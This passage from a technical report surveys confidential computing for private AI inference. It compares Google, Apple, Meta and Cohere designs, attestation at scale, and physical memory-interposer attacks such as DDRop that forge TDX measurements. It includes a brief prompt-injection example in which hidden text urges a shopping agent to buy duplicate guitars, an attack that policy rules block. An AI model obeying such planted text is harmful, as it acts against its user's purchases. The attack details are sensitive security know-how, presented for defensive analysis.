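4. **Inference server.** The frontend passes the request to other confidential VMs, which pass it to the TPU servers that run Gemini. At each connection, both machines prove to each other that they hold valid credentials. Google issues these only to machines that pass attestation.
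5. **Stored state and logs.** The servers discard the prompt when the session ends. By default, no user data may leave through logs, monitoring tools or the memory dumps that programs write when they crash.

The phone checks only the frontend directly. It relies on the frontend, and on each approved server after it, to reject unapproved servers. The token server, the relay and the routing equipment don't need to attest their software to keep the prompt secret, because they never have the key to decrypt it.

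If an engineer put an ordinary spam filter between the frontend and the model, and the frontend's software connected to it, the filter's administrators could read every prompt, even though the evidence from all the other machines would still be correct. Phala's monitoring dashboard was a similar weak point.

Keeping answers confidential also depends on the customer's own systems. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the company that owns the data controls where answers go and how long it keeps answers and logs. If it copies decrypted answers into an ordinary log, anyone who breaks into that log can read them.

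The relay makes it harder for an attacker to target one person's requests. Suppose an attacker has broken into one of a service's 1,000 servers. If the service distributes requests at random, the attacker sees 0.1% of them, so a user who sends 20 a day has one exposed about every 50 days. But an attacker who could recognise that user's traffic might divert all of it to the compromised server.

The security company NCC Group reviewed Google's service between April and September 2025. According to The Hacker News (2025), NCC Group found that timing differences in the relay could "unmask" users under certain conditions. The flaw would reveal who sent a request but not its contents. Google rated the risk as low because traffic from many users makes the timing noisy, though this defence is weaker when few people are using the service.

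### Four companies' designs

| Service | Root of trust | Who checks the evidence | Published software | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, on its own chips | Apple | The user's device | Server software | Auditors and researchers |
| Apple, in Google Cloud | Intel, NVIDIA and Google | The user's device | Host software; the rest promised | Research access promised |
| Google Private AI Compute | AMD for CPUs, Google for TPUs | Google in 2025; devices too under the 2026 plan | Hashes of server programs | NCC Group |
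| Meta Private Processing | AMD and NVIDIA | The WhatsApp app | Hashes of server software | Trail of Bits |
| Cohere Model Vault | Intel or AMD, and NVIDIA | The customer's proxy or Intel | Promised | Planned once the code is open |

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple made the chips, operating system, servers and phones, so outsiders had no second company's signature to rely on. To compensate, Apple let others inspect the service. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* says the company gave auditors and selected researchers early access to a virtual research environment, then opened it to everyone. Converge Digest adds that Apple devices check the servers' software against public transparency logs, and that outside relays and anonymous authentication keep Apple from linking requests to users.

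In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to NVIDIA GPUs in Google's data centres. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) lists the hardware as Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode, and Titan, Google's own security chip. Google operates these machines, but according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple devices will trust only software that Apple has approved.

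Several features of the extended PCC address problems from earlier sections:

- For any component that could leak user data if compromised, attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. One vendor's stolen key should therefore not be enough to forge the evidence.
- Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the service. If devices refuse machines that are not in the ledger, an attacker can't divert requests to a genuine server bought elsewhere.
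- A separate confidential VM, which receives no outside input, holds the attested keys. An intruder who exploited the inference program, as happened at NEAR AI, could still read requests there but would have a harder time stealing the key needed for a relay attack.
- A dedicated process handles the first reading of each request's network data, and the service frequently restarts the inference software that requests share. This limits how long an intruder can stay.

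Apple also counts the firmware and the host's operating system as part of the trusted computing base, although a confidential VM is usually assumed to make the host's software irrelevant. Apple does this because privileged software on the host could exploit side channels. This leaves much more code to inspect, so Apple and Google built an open-source host stack. Users still have to trust Apple not to approve malicious software, or trust researchers to notice if it does.

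The expansion began as a preview, with the full set of protections arriving gradually over the summer. InfoQ (2026) reported that Apple's own servers continue to run in parallel and that the companies had not disclosed capacity or regions. Apple planned to update its security guide later in the year.

Users of Google's own service have to trust Google for more of the hardware. The confidential VMs rely on AMD's keys, but the TPU servers were a "hardened" platform that relied on Google's keys and gave staff no way to open a command line. In 2025 Google published only hashes of the server programs, which don't reveal whether a program copies prompts. The software record and audit results that Pogorelec describes followed in September 2026.

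AMD may soon help protect Google's TPUs. In November 2026 Google announced the TPU 8tx, which combines its accelerator with AMD processors. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, AMD's technology checks each accelerator's identity and configuration before giving it access to protected memory. According to Google's documentation at the time, customers still could not attach TPUs to confidential VMs, and important security details were unpublished. If Private AI Compute moves to this hardware, outsiders will have AMD's evidence for more of the path, but they will still depend on Google for the accelerator itself.

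Meta's Private Processing sends WhatsApp users' requests through a third-party relay to confidential VMs, and the app checks their attestation evidence. Because of the relay flaw described in the previous section, users also depend on Meta to keep the server's private key inside the TEE.

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells to businesses and gives each customer a separate deployment. It added confidential computing to its Model Vault in September 2026 at no extra charge. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* states that the design hides data from Cohere's staff, the cloud provider, the Kubernetes control plane and the load balancer. Cohere's *Security Model* states that customers still have to trust components that include the CPU, the GPU, their firmware and Intel's Trust Authority. It also warns that outsiders can see the timing and size of requests and which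 model the customer is calling.

The processor in a Cohere server determines who verifies it. According to Cohere's documentation, a proxy on the customer's side checks the evidence itself for AMD machines. For Intel machines, Trust Authority checks the evidence and issues a token, which the proxy accepts. To keep the results recent, the proxy sends AMD machines a nonce, while Cohere relies on the Intel tokens expiring after a few minutes. Since Cohere supplies the proxy, a customer who distrusts the company has to inspect that program too.

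Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*, found it unclear whether verification happens once at start-up or for every request. A Cohere director said every answer comes with an attestation report. The bigger gap is that Cohere had only promised to publish the serving software. Until it does, customers have to take Cohere's word that the software doesn't keep their prompts.

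### Private inference for frontier models

Of these services, only Google's runs a leading laboratory's own general-purpose models. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, December 2026) says that OpenAI's and Anthropic's zero-data-retention arrangements state a policy but give users no evidence that the software enforces it. OpenAI had said in November that it was testing private inference.

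Microsoft rents out confidential hardware on its Azure cloud, where smaller companies can build a service around a model of their choice. One such service is solstone, a journal app that normally runs a small model on the user's computer and uses Azure when the computer is too slow. *Confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) explains that the app itself checks the processor's report, the GPU's evidence, and a virtual TPM's record of what the machine started, and sends nothing if any check fails.

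The reference values are part of the app's open-source code, so changing them requires a new public release. This prevents the company from secretly making one user's app accept a malicious server. However, a server update with a new measurement has to wait until users have installed a new version of the app. This delay is manageable for a small service, but not for one that updates thousands of servers every week.

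### Fleets that keep changing

A large service adds servers when demand rises and shuts them down when demand falls. A scheduler decides which machine runs each program. During a rolling update, the operator replaces the software on a few machines at a time, so the old and new versions both serve users for hours or days. The client therefore can't have a list of all these machines in advance.

It may not even be able to list the acceptable measurements. Jing, Steiner and colleagues (2025), in *Using Recursive Attestation to Scale Trust in Modern Heterogeneous Cloud Architectures*, point out that changing a VM's memory size can change its start-up measurement, though the service is the same. Suppose a fleet has three CPU firmware versions, three GPU firmware versions, two VM images and four memory sizes. If one hash covered the whole stack, the client would need

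$$3 \times 3 \times 2 \times 4 = 72$$

reference values. Separate measurements for each would reduce the list to 12 values, but the client would still have to update it with every change.

Rolling updates also make it harder to withdraw flawed old versions. If clients reject the old measurement too early, they refuse servers that the operator hasn't updated yet. A sensible policy is to approve the new measurement first, wait for the last old server to shut down, and then remove the old measurement.

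A VM can also move after the client has checked it. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced that Google Cloud could move certain confidential VMs between machines during maintenance without stopping them. A client that approved a VM because of the chip it was running on would then need to check the new chip.

The usual solution is a central verifier, such as Contrast's Coordinator or Google's internal key service, which checks the machines on the client's behalf. Customers of Google Cloud's Confidential Space can also use Intel's Trust Authority, which Lugani and Narjala say separates verification from the cloud provider. On Intel hardware, however, Intel both certifies the chip and owns the verifier.

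### Services that attest other services

A central verifier works less well when a service depends on other companies' services. Jing and colleagues give the example of a hospital app that sends CT scans to an outside company's cancer-detection model and keeps files with a storage provider. The storage provider may use another company's disks, which the hospital's app can't contact. In recursive attestation, each service checks the services it directly uses, and its own identity includes the rules for those checks.

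The design separates the check on the machines from the check on the services. It builds on FractOS, a research operating system for data centres, and works as follows:

1. The operator starts an infrastructure agent in a TEE. This program knows how to check evidence from different chip makers and has a policy on acceptable machines.
2. Each new machine runs a deployment agent, which sends its evidence to the infrastructure agent. If the evidence passes, the machine receives a private key that the whole cluster shares.
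3. The hospital attests the infrastructure agent once, reads its policy and obtains the matching public key. It uses that key to encrypt the instructions for starting its app.
4. An untrusted scheduler picks a machine. Only an approved deployment agent can decrypt the instructions, check the app's image and start it.
5. The deployment agent computes an "abstract service identity", which is a hash of the settings that should be the same in every copy of the app. Memory size and thread count don't affect it.
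6. When the app connects to the cancer-detection service, trusted FractOS software compares that service's identity with the value the hospital expects. The service checks its own suppliers in the same way.

In simplified form, if service $A$ depends on $B$, and $B$ depends on $C$, their identities are

$$I_C = H(c_C), \qquad I_B = H(c_B \,\|\, I_C), \qquad I_A = H(c_A \,\|\, I_B)$$

where $c$ stands for a service's own settings. The hospital can check $I_B$ without contacting $C$. The operator can add a hundred copies of $B$ behind a load balancer and the value stays the same. If the load balancer reads the requests, though, the app has to check the load balancer, which then checks the copies.

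Under this formula, when the disk company changes a setting in $C$, the identities of $B$ and $A$ change too, so every customer above has to approve a new value. A service could avoid this by accepting any version the disk company has signed, but then its customers would have to trust that company's future releases.

Another weakness is that the identity leaves out start-up arguments, because reordering them would change the hash. A copy started with logging on could therefore have the same identity as one started without it. Confidential AI's key-release policy closes this gap. Jing and colleagues leave each client to make sure the identity covers every file and variable that affects a service's behaviour.

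Recursion removes the need for a central list of services, but machines still need a central verifier, which is the infrastructure agent. Because the machines share a private key, anyone who extracted it from one could decrypt start-up instructions meant for all the others. The threat model excludes side channels and physical tampering, the most likely ways to extract the key.

In tests on two servers, attestation raised the median time to start a program from 17.7 to 18.0 milliseconds. Opening a connection took 63 to 141 microseconds with attestation, compared with 45 to 55 without it. These figures cover only the identity checks, because the servers' Intel processors were too old to support TDX.

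### Several agents in one service

An AI agent may depend on a model from one company, an adapter from another and tools from several more, and it may delegate work to other agents. Giving each agent its own confidential VM is slow and wasteful. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured start-up time of about 18 seconds per VM, and AMD's technology limits a server to roughly 500 such VMs.

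The Omega system puts many agents in one confidential VM and uses AMD's privilege levels to separate them. A small monitor runs at the highest level and records what the machine starts. The software that schedules agents and enforces rules runs at the next level. The agents and the model run below that, and can reach the network or the disk only through the levels above.

Omega's "differential attestation" avoids measuring the same things repeatedly. The user first sends a nonce and receives a CPU report bound to the GPU's evidence, as described in the section on GPUs. Omega measures the model, the adapter and the agent's code when it first loads them and keeps the results in protected memory. For each later request, it measures only the input, the user's policy and the output, then combines the new measurements with the saved ones in a new report.

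| Part measured | Time | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Platform, including the GPU | 8.3 seconds | Once per user |
| Model | 15.6 seconds | When first loaded |
| Agent | 1.6 seconds | When first loaded |
| Input and output | About 0.2 seconds | Every request |

The four steps take 25.7 seconds in total when run one after another. Repeating them for 100 requests would take about 43 minutes, but differential attestation cuts that to about 46 seconds. The remaining 0.2 seconds per request is acceptable for an agent that works for a minute, but noticeable in a chat.

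Bodea and colleagues used Tamarin, an automated prover for security protocols, to check the design. They proved that if the user accepts a report, a genuine Omega system computed the result with the required model, code and policy, and an attacker on the network knows neither the request nor the result. The proof assumes that the chips' reports are sound and that Omega has a secure attested channel to the registry from which it fetches models and agents. The second assumption needs its own proof because many attested TLS designs have failed.

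The prototype ran on AMD processors with an NVIDIA H100. Agents completed each step of web-browsing tasks 5–20% faster than when each agent had its own confidential VM, mainly because they started sooner and exchanged messages through shared memory. The steps took 36% longer on average than in unprotected containers, and the first token of an answer arrived after 31 milliseconds instead of 20. The step times exclude the time spent on measurements.

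The tests also ran without the privilege levels meant to isolate the agents, because the prototype did not yet include them. Bodea and colleagues estimate from a separate measurement that switching levels would add at most 0.03% to the total time. That seems plausible, but the tests provide no evidence that agents can't read each other's data. Putting the agents in one VM also means that a flaw in the shared scheduling software could expose them all, whereas separate VMs would contain the damage.

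Omega also checks every tool call and every message between agents against a policy outside the agents' control. In one example, a shopping agent reads hidden text saying that guitars must always be bought in pairs, but a rule limits the number of purchases to one. Another rule requires the user's approval before any money transfer. Such rules help only if someone anticipates which actions need a limit.

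### Abuse, bugs and court orders

An operator that can't read prompts also can't easily tell when someone uses its model to plan a crime. But keeping the data can lose it business. Kerner cites reports that NVIDIA, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models in September 2026 after Anthropic changed its data retention policy. NVIDIA moved sensitive work to its own models, and Booz Allen barred Anthropic's models from proprietary cybersecurity work.

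A possible compromise is to run an abuse filter inside the TEE and let out only a short warning. The filter then has to be part of the measured software, or the operator could quietly change it to report, for example, everyone who asks about a particular politician. But publishing the filter so that outsiders can check it also helps abusers practise getting past it, a problem Jin and colleagues raised about public guardrails.

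Anonymity also hides the patterns across many interactions that OpenAI wants to detect. In Google's design, the prompt is never sent with the user's identity, so a filter could refuse one dangerous request but couldn't detect that the same person had split a plan into 50 harmless-looking ones. To link those requests, the service would have to keep some history under a pseudonym, which an attacker might use to single out the person's traffic. A service can keep the history inside a TEE, but it still gives up some of the protection that the relay and the anonymous tokens provide.

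Debugging is harder too. Google allows no human access to user data, even in "break glass" emergencies, when engineers would normally override access controls. Its staff receive only statistics that combine many users' data, with random noise added so that no individual stands out. Engineers can tell from these that 2% of requests are failing, but not why one user's request crashes the server. They have to reproduce such a bug with test data, so some rare bugs will probably last longer.

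Google's rule also gives the police no special access. A court could order the company to hand over past prompts, but the company couldn't comply if the servers had discarded them. Metadata is easier to obtain. The relay has users' addresses and the service has the arrival times of requests, so an authority with records from both might match them by time.

A court might instead order the operator to change the software so that it records future prompts. Attestation doesn't prevent this, but a transparency log can make it hard to do secretly. The weak point in Apple's design is that Apple approves its own software, so a government could order it to approve a version whose changes are hard to spot.

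Businesses that use agents may want a record for regulators. Omega keeps an encrypted, tamper-evident log of what each agent did and which rules it passed, and Bodea and colleagues expect authorities to use it to check compliance on demand. The log is a detailed history of the user's work, so if the operator holds the decryption keys, it can read much of what the TEE was meant to hide.

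## Physical attacks and trust in chip makers and operators

Confidential computing protects a workload from the machine's owner only if the owner can't tamper with the hardware. But an owner can open the case, and since 2025 researchers have repeatedly shown that a cheap device in a memory slot can defeat the protection. Companies often sell confidential computing with the argument that this protection means customers don't have to trust the operator.

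The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, lists four kinds of attacker: another tenant of the same server, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access, and the chip's manufacturer or a company in its supply chain. Confidential computing aims to stop tenants and administrators. Chip makers explicitly exclude physical attacks, and the design assumes an honest manufacturer. A cloud operator employs the administrators and also controls access to the building, which gives it the access needed for physical attacks.

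Software alone can sometimes break the protection too. The Mior attack on AMD SEV-SNP reroutes the security processor's memory traffic to a device that the attacker controls. According to XCA, the start-up checks then pass even though critical memory protections remain uninitialised. A chip maker can often fix such a flaw with new firmware, and verifiers can then refuse the old version. Verifiers can't do this for the physical attacks of 2025 because no repaired version exists.

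### Why memory encryption repeats itself

The processor encrypts a confidential VM's data before sending it to the memory modules. Sakurai explains that current server TEEs use algorithms such as AES-XEX and AES-XTS, which work on small blocks of data. In simplified form, the processor computes

$$C = E_K(P \oplus T_a) \oplus T_a$$

where $P$ is the data, $K$ is the encryption key, $\oplus$ combines two strings bit by bit, and $T_a$ is a value that depends on the physical address $a$. Because of $T_a$, the same data looks different at different addresses. But nothing in the formula changes over time, so writing the same data to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext. Encryption with this property is called deterministic.

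Suppose a VM stores a yes-or-no answer at a fixed address. An attacker watching the memory traffic sees one of two ciphertexts, and once they learn which one means "yes", they can read every later answer without the key. The same method works for any data with few possible values, including intermediate values in some cryptographic calculations.

Digital signatures are especially vulnerable to small leaks. In ECDSA, a common signature scheme, the signer picks a new secret number $k$ for each signature $(r, s)$. Anyone who learns $k$ can compute the private key

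$$d = r^{-1}(sk - z) \bmod q$$

where $z$ comes from the signed message and $q$ is a public constant. An attacker who worked out $k$ for a single signature could therefore sign anything in the machine's name.

The memory encryption formula also provides no freshness. If an old ciphertext remains at address $a$, it decrypts correctly to the old data, and the processor can't detect that newer data should be there. Storage rollback exploits the same weakness on a disk, but an attacker can roll back memory while the VM is running.

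To solve both problems, the processor could include a counter in the encryption and increase it with every write. Each piece of memory would need its own counter, and there would be far too many to keep on the chip. If the processor kept the counters in ordinary memory, an attacker could restore an old counter along with the old data. The processor would therefore need a tree over the counters, with only the root on the chip, much like the hash tree for model weights.

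Such a tree is expensive for a large memory. Suppose the processor protects memory in 64-byte lines, and each 64-byte node of the tree has room for eight entries. The tree then takes up

$$\frac{1}{8} + \frac{1}{64} + \frac{1}{512} + \dots = \frac{1}{7}$$

of the size of the memory it protects. For the 128 megabytes of early SGX, this would be about 18 megabytes in seven levels. A server with one terabyte would need about 146 gigabytes in 12 levels, and reading one line could require up to 12 extra reads. Real designs can pack counters more tightly and keep the upper levels in a cache, but the cost still grows with the memory.

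Intel's older SGX for consumer machines varied the encryption with every write. Sakurai writes that Intel has discontinued this version, partly for performance reasons. Intel and AMD chose capacity and speed over this protection for AI servers, which may hold hundreds of gigabytes of data. That was reasonable, since they never meant these products to resist physical attacks.

### The attacks of 2025

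An interposer is a small circuit board that an attacker places between a memory module and its slot. A passive interposer records the traffic, and an active one also changes it. The first three attacks in the table appeared in 2025, and DDRop followed in September 2026. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

| Attack | Memory | Type | Cost of equipment | Effect on attestation |
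|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Passive | About $1,000 | Steals an SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Active | Under $50 | Falsifies AMD evidence |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Passive | Under $1,000 | Steals Intel attestation keys |
| DDRop | DDR5 | Active | $159 | Forges the launch measurement on TDX |

Earlier work estimated that recording memory traffic would cost around $170,000. WireTap and TEE.fail cut this to under $1,000 by using second-hand logic analysers, instruments that record electrical signals. WireTap used repeating ciphertexts to recover SGX's signing key. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, describes forgeries made with this key as indistinguishable from a genuine enclave's evidence.

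Battering RAM costs less because it doesn't need to record anything. Its interposer behaves normally while the machine starts, then turns malicious "with just a flip of a switch," according to the researchers (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). It makes two addresses refer to the same physical location. Keysight reports that this lets an attacker read and change SGX memory in plaintext and falsify attestation for AMD VMs.

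The timing defeats the flag for duplicate addresses that AMD had added to its attestation report only months earlier, because the machine can become vulnerable a minute after the flag was accurately checked.

The two DDR4 attacks left open whether newer servers were safe. In October 2025, TEE.fail showed that passive attacks work on newer servers too. According to The Hacker News (2025), a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix extracted keys from Intel TDX and from AMD SEV-SNP, even with Ciphertext Hiding enabled. This AMD feature stops the host's software from reading a VM's ciphertext, but an interposer reads it from the wires. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as affected. Besides physical access, the attacker needs control of the operating system's kernel. According to Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure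 Enclaves* (2025), the attack takes three minutes.

A memory interposer attack on an Intel chip endangers more people than one on an AMD chip. Sakurai points out that the attestation key for SGX and TDX is held in main memory, where an interposer can expose it. AMD's security processor signs the evidence for SEV-SNP, so reading a VM's memory doesn't reveal the signing key. An attacker can still steal secrets from a particular AMD VM, but someone with a stolen Intel key can produce valid-looking evidence on any computer, even one with no TEE, until verifiers start rejecting that key.

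A stolen Intel key also undermines attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, because an attacker can attach a genuine report from an unrelated GPU to a forged report from the VM. The client then sends its prompts to an unprotected server. The GPU's own signing key remains secret, so a verifier that checked only NVIDIA's certificates would not detect the attack.

### DDRop

*Battering RAM* predicted that a more advanced interposer might work on DDR5. Some of the same researchers then helped to build one. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes the board, which drops writes to memory. The parts cost $159 per system in a batch of ten, not counting research and assembly. The team published the designs and firmware, and the paper is in the 2026 programme of CCS, a leading security conference.

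DDR5's redesigned command format blocks Battering RAM's address trick. DDRop instead makes the memory module treat a write as faulty and discard it, and stops the module's error signal from reaching the processor. The old ciphertext stays in place, and the processor later accepts it as current. DDRop runs at the memory's normal speed, whereas earlier DDR5 interposers had to slow the memory to suit old laboratory equipment, which might have made them detectable.

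On Intel TDX, the researchers used the missing writes to take control of page tables, the lists that translate a VM's addresses into physical ones. Intel's trusted firmware manages and encrypts these tables, and it first fills each new table with empty entries. If DDRop drops those writes, the table keeps ciphertext that the attacker prepared earlier and that decrypts to entries the attacker chose. The attacker's own VM can then reach any physical address on the machine. This step works every time and doesn't require a bug in the victim's software.

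What the attacker can do next depends on which of TDX's two memory protection modes the operator has chosen:

| Attack | Logical integrity (default) | Cryptographic integrity (stronger) |
|---|---|---|
| Forge the launch measurement of the attacker's own VM | Works | Works |
| Switch a victim's VM to debug mode and read its memory | Works | Blocked |

To read a victim VM's memory, the attacker overwrites the record that contains the VM's debug setting. The record uses a different encryption key, so the new contents decrypt to random bits, and each attempt has a 50% chance of switching debugging on. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is $1 - 2^{-5}$, or about 97%. The host then copies the VM's memory through the normal debug function and restores the original record. The VM keeps running, and its attestation status looks the same as before.

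The stronger mode prevents this because it detects tampering across different keys, but it doesn't stop an attacker from changing the record of their own VM, which uses the attacker's key. De Meulemeester and colleagues started a VM they controlled, replaced its launch measurement with that of a legitimate workload, and obtained a valid report.

Suppose the operator in the earlier worked example had a TDX server and used this attack. The VM would run the altered kernel, but its report would contain the approved value of MRTD. The runtime registers wouldn't expose the change either, because the VM's software extends them and could enter the expected values. All six checks would pass, and the model owner would release the key to the weights. The stronger mode therefore protects VMs that are already running unaltered software, but not customers who are deciding whether to trust a new VM.

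According to The Hacker News, the researchers describe DDRop as the first active interposer attack on DDR5 and the first to break the integrity of a fully updated TDX system. DDRop also interferes with VMs on AMD SEV-SNP, but the researchers demonstrated forged measurements only on Intel's platform. Unlike someone with a stolen signing key, a DDRop attacker has to use the machine that contains the interposer.

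### Outside the threat model

Intel wrote that TEE.fail did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. AMD had also declined to fix an attack that makes two addresses share one memory location. Its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* refers to the published SEV-SNP threat model, which excludes that attack.

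De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data from the cloud provider, which has physical access to its own machines. After one brief visit to install the board, the attacker can do the rest in software. The visitor might be a technician or contractor, or a law enforcement agency might compel the operator to give access. Somebody could also plant the board, or a modified memory module, before the server reaches the data centre. KU Leuven (2025), where several of the Battering RAM researchers work, said the earlier attack leaves no trace.

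The chip makers are right that they never promised to stop these attacks, so the strongest complaint is about how companies sell the technology. Customers rarely read the tables in a processor's technical papers. ANSSI observes that commercial providers often present confidential computing as no less secure than running the workload on the customer's own premises, which implies resistance to physical attacks.

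Declaring the attacks out of scope also affects verifiers. Sardar and colleagues list WireTap and TEE.fail as having no CVE number, which security teams use to track vulnerabilities. A company that checks its servers against a list of CVEs would therefore miss both. Raising the minimum firmware version, the usual response to a flaw, doesn't help when the new firmware encrypts memory in the same way. A verifier can reject chips or keys it knows are compromised, but a passive attack gives it no sign of which ones are.

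A lasting repair requires new processors. Sakurai writes that the encryption engine inside the chip has to change and that waiting for such a repair was not realistic as of 2026. A full counter tree would take up memory and slow down every program that reads memory heavily. *SecDDR* (2022) proposes an approach with less overhead, which protects the connection between the processor and its memory. If the memory modules have to take part, their makers would also have to change their products. Software can prevent some leaks by disguising repeated values, but The Hacker News reports that these countermeasures are likely to add a lot of overhead. They also wouldn't restore a write that DDRop had dropped.

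### Proving who holds the machine

An attacker needs physical access to the server to use an interposer, so several schemes add a check of who holds the machine. This check would also stop a diversion attack that sends a client to a server in the attacker's possession.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for a registered cloud provider | Only SEV-SNP, and intended only for cloud providers |
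| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner | Only SGX and TDX |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a TPM | Slower, and adds the TPM's own weaknesses |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | The organisation must keep its list of chips accurate |

The comparison comes from Sakurai, who designed TEE Anchor and has an interest in its looking good.

AMD's VLEK, a provider-specific signing key, shows that an attestation report came from a machine registered to that provider. With Intel chips, the owner endorses each machine without Intel's involvement. The owner collects the machine's unique identifier and signs a certificate for it, and the verifier compares this identifier with the one in Intel's certificate for the chip.

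TEE Anchor extends the same idea to chips from several makers. An organisation reads a chip's identifier from evidence signed by the chip maker, then signs a certificate containing that identifier. The verifier carries out ordinary attestation, then compares the identifier in the evidence with the one in the certificate. TEE Anchor uses the chip's identifier rather than its attestation key because the key changes with firmware updates. When the organisation sells or retires a server, it can revoke the certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

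The extra check took 5.2 milliseconds on Intel TDX, or 36% of the time for ordinary verification. On SGX it took 5.5 milliseconds, but this was 4.5% of the total because that test included contacting a remote verifier. The prototype also handles AMD and Arm chips, although the Arm tests used an emulator because no suitable hardware was available.

Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) links the VM's evidence to a TPM in the host, whose key the cloud provider has certified. Sakurai cites about 300 milliseconds for a signed report from a virtual TPM and 550 milliseconds for one from a physical TPM. These times are not directly comparable with TEE Anchor's, because they measure producing a new signature rather than checking an existing certificate. A half-second delay matters little for a server that attests once at start-up. A flaw in the TPM is a stronger objection, because it could break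 the proof even if the processor is sound.

All these schemes would catch an attacker who steals a key from their own machine, provided the key's certificate identifies the machine. The verifier would see that the chip is not one of the provider's. But the schemes can fail if an attacker compromises a chip before the provider buys it. The attacker could extract the chip's Intel key during shipping, then wait for the provider to endorse the chip. Sakurai recommends resetting such secrets when the server is installed, and otherwise leaves supply-chain attacks to the organisation.

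None of the schemes protects the customer from the organisation that signs the certificate. If a cloud provider puts DDRop in one of its own servers, the chip's identifier still matches, the certificate is valid, and the machine is in the provider's data centre. The customer therefore has to trust the provider's guards, technicians and purchasing department, although attestation was supposed to make trusting the provider unnecessary.

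### Who can accept trusting the operator

Many cloud customers find this acceptable. They already rely on a large provider to guard its buildings, and their more likely attackers are network intruders and individual employees. A remote intruder may control the server's software but can't install an interposer, while a technician may be able to open the case but not have the administrator's passwords. With attestation, an attack requires both kinds of access, so the two must cooperate or one person must have both. The provider can make this less likely by keeping the roles separate and recording who opens each machine.

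ANSSI similarly recommends turning on confidential VMs as an additional layer of defence but advises against relying on them if the provider might be hostile. Such customers should change providers or use dedicated hardware in a controlled building. This is sound advice for a ministry or a bank, but a small company that wants to use a proprietary model may have neither option, in which case partial protection from the operator is better than none.

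Operators are much harder to trust in a decentralised GPU market, where strangers rent out their machines. The operator has unlimited time alone with the hardware and may earn more from stealing model weights than from rent. A certificate in which operators vouch for their own servers does not reassure a customer who distrusts them, so someone else needs to vouch for the machine's location.

Sakurai describes the Proof of Cloud Alliance's public registry, which several organisations run jointly and which links chip identifiers to physical locations. Members may visit a machine to confirm where it is, or use radio tags that reveal tampering, and a majority must approve each addition. The registry works for sellers who rent space in a professional data centre if they can't open the machines unsupervised. It doesn't work for a server in somebody's garage, because the owner could install an interposer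 after a member confirms the location. Customers of such a seller should send only work they would be willing to make public.

Rival states have even less reason to trust the operator. Suppose two governments agree to limit how they train large models, and each wants to check the other's data centres by attestation. The government being checked controls the building and can also pressure suppliers and hire the best hardware engineers, so its endorsement adds no assurance. ANSSI notes that confidential computing explicitly excludes state-level attackers in the supply chain from its threat model, so chip signatures alone can't settle whether a government is complying. Inspectors from both sides would have to control access to the machines, for example with seals and cameras, and inspect the memory slots before the machines start.

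The governments would also have to agree on a chip maker, but the United States has no reason to accept a signature from China's Hygon, and China has little reason to accept one from Intel. Requiring evidence from both companies' chips would make it harder for either government to forge a signature, but it wouldn't prevent an interposer attack.

### What the chip maker could do

Even if the building is perfectly guarded, the customer still depends on the company that made the processor. The Swiss cybersecurity agency, NCSC, wrote in May 2025 that, in practice, TEE users have to trust the hardware supplier.

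A dishonest chip maker could forge attestations without an interposer because it controls the root key. It could certify a signing key of its own and attribute it to a chip that doesn't exist. A verifier would follow the certificates to the correct root and find nothing wrong. The maker could also sign firmware that leaks data or reports false measurements, and customers who can't see the source code would have trouble noticing.

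Independent evaluation could reduce this dependence, but little has been done. ANSSI reported in October 2025 that none of the main platforms (Intel's, AMD's or Arm's) had undergone a Common Criteria evaluation, the internationally recognised process in which accredited laboratories test security products. There was also no Common Criteria profile for this type of technology. Trust in the chips therefore depends on the makers' documentation and on outside researchers who look for flaws.

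A chip maker that wanted to attack a particular customer would usually need help from the operator or the network provider. To use a forged certificate, it would need someone to redirect the customer's traffic to a false server, and to use altered firmware, it would have to get the firmware onto the right machine. If the operator and the chip maker are independent companies, each is some protection against the other. Google runs its own TPUs in its own data centres, which removes most of that separation, while Apple preserves it by requiring two independent roots of trust.

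Commercially independent companies may still answer to the same government. Techzine argues that an American surveillance law, RISAA, requires hardware makers such as Intel and AMD to give US intelligence agencies access, even to systems that a European company runs in Europe. It also points to the Management Engine, a small computer built into most of their processors.

A law may oblige a company to help, but the company can only hand over access that it has or can create. The presence of a Management Engine doesn't prove that Intel can read a particular confidential VM. But a chip maker can sign new firmware and certificates, and customers have no good way to detect a secret order to misuse that ability. The risk is greatest where one government can compel both the chip maker and the operator, as the US government could with an American cloud running on American processors. A European operator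 would be harder for it to compel.

### Digital sovereignty

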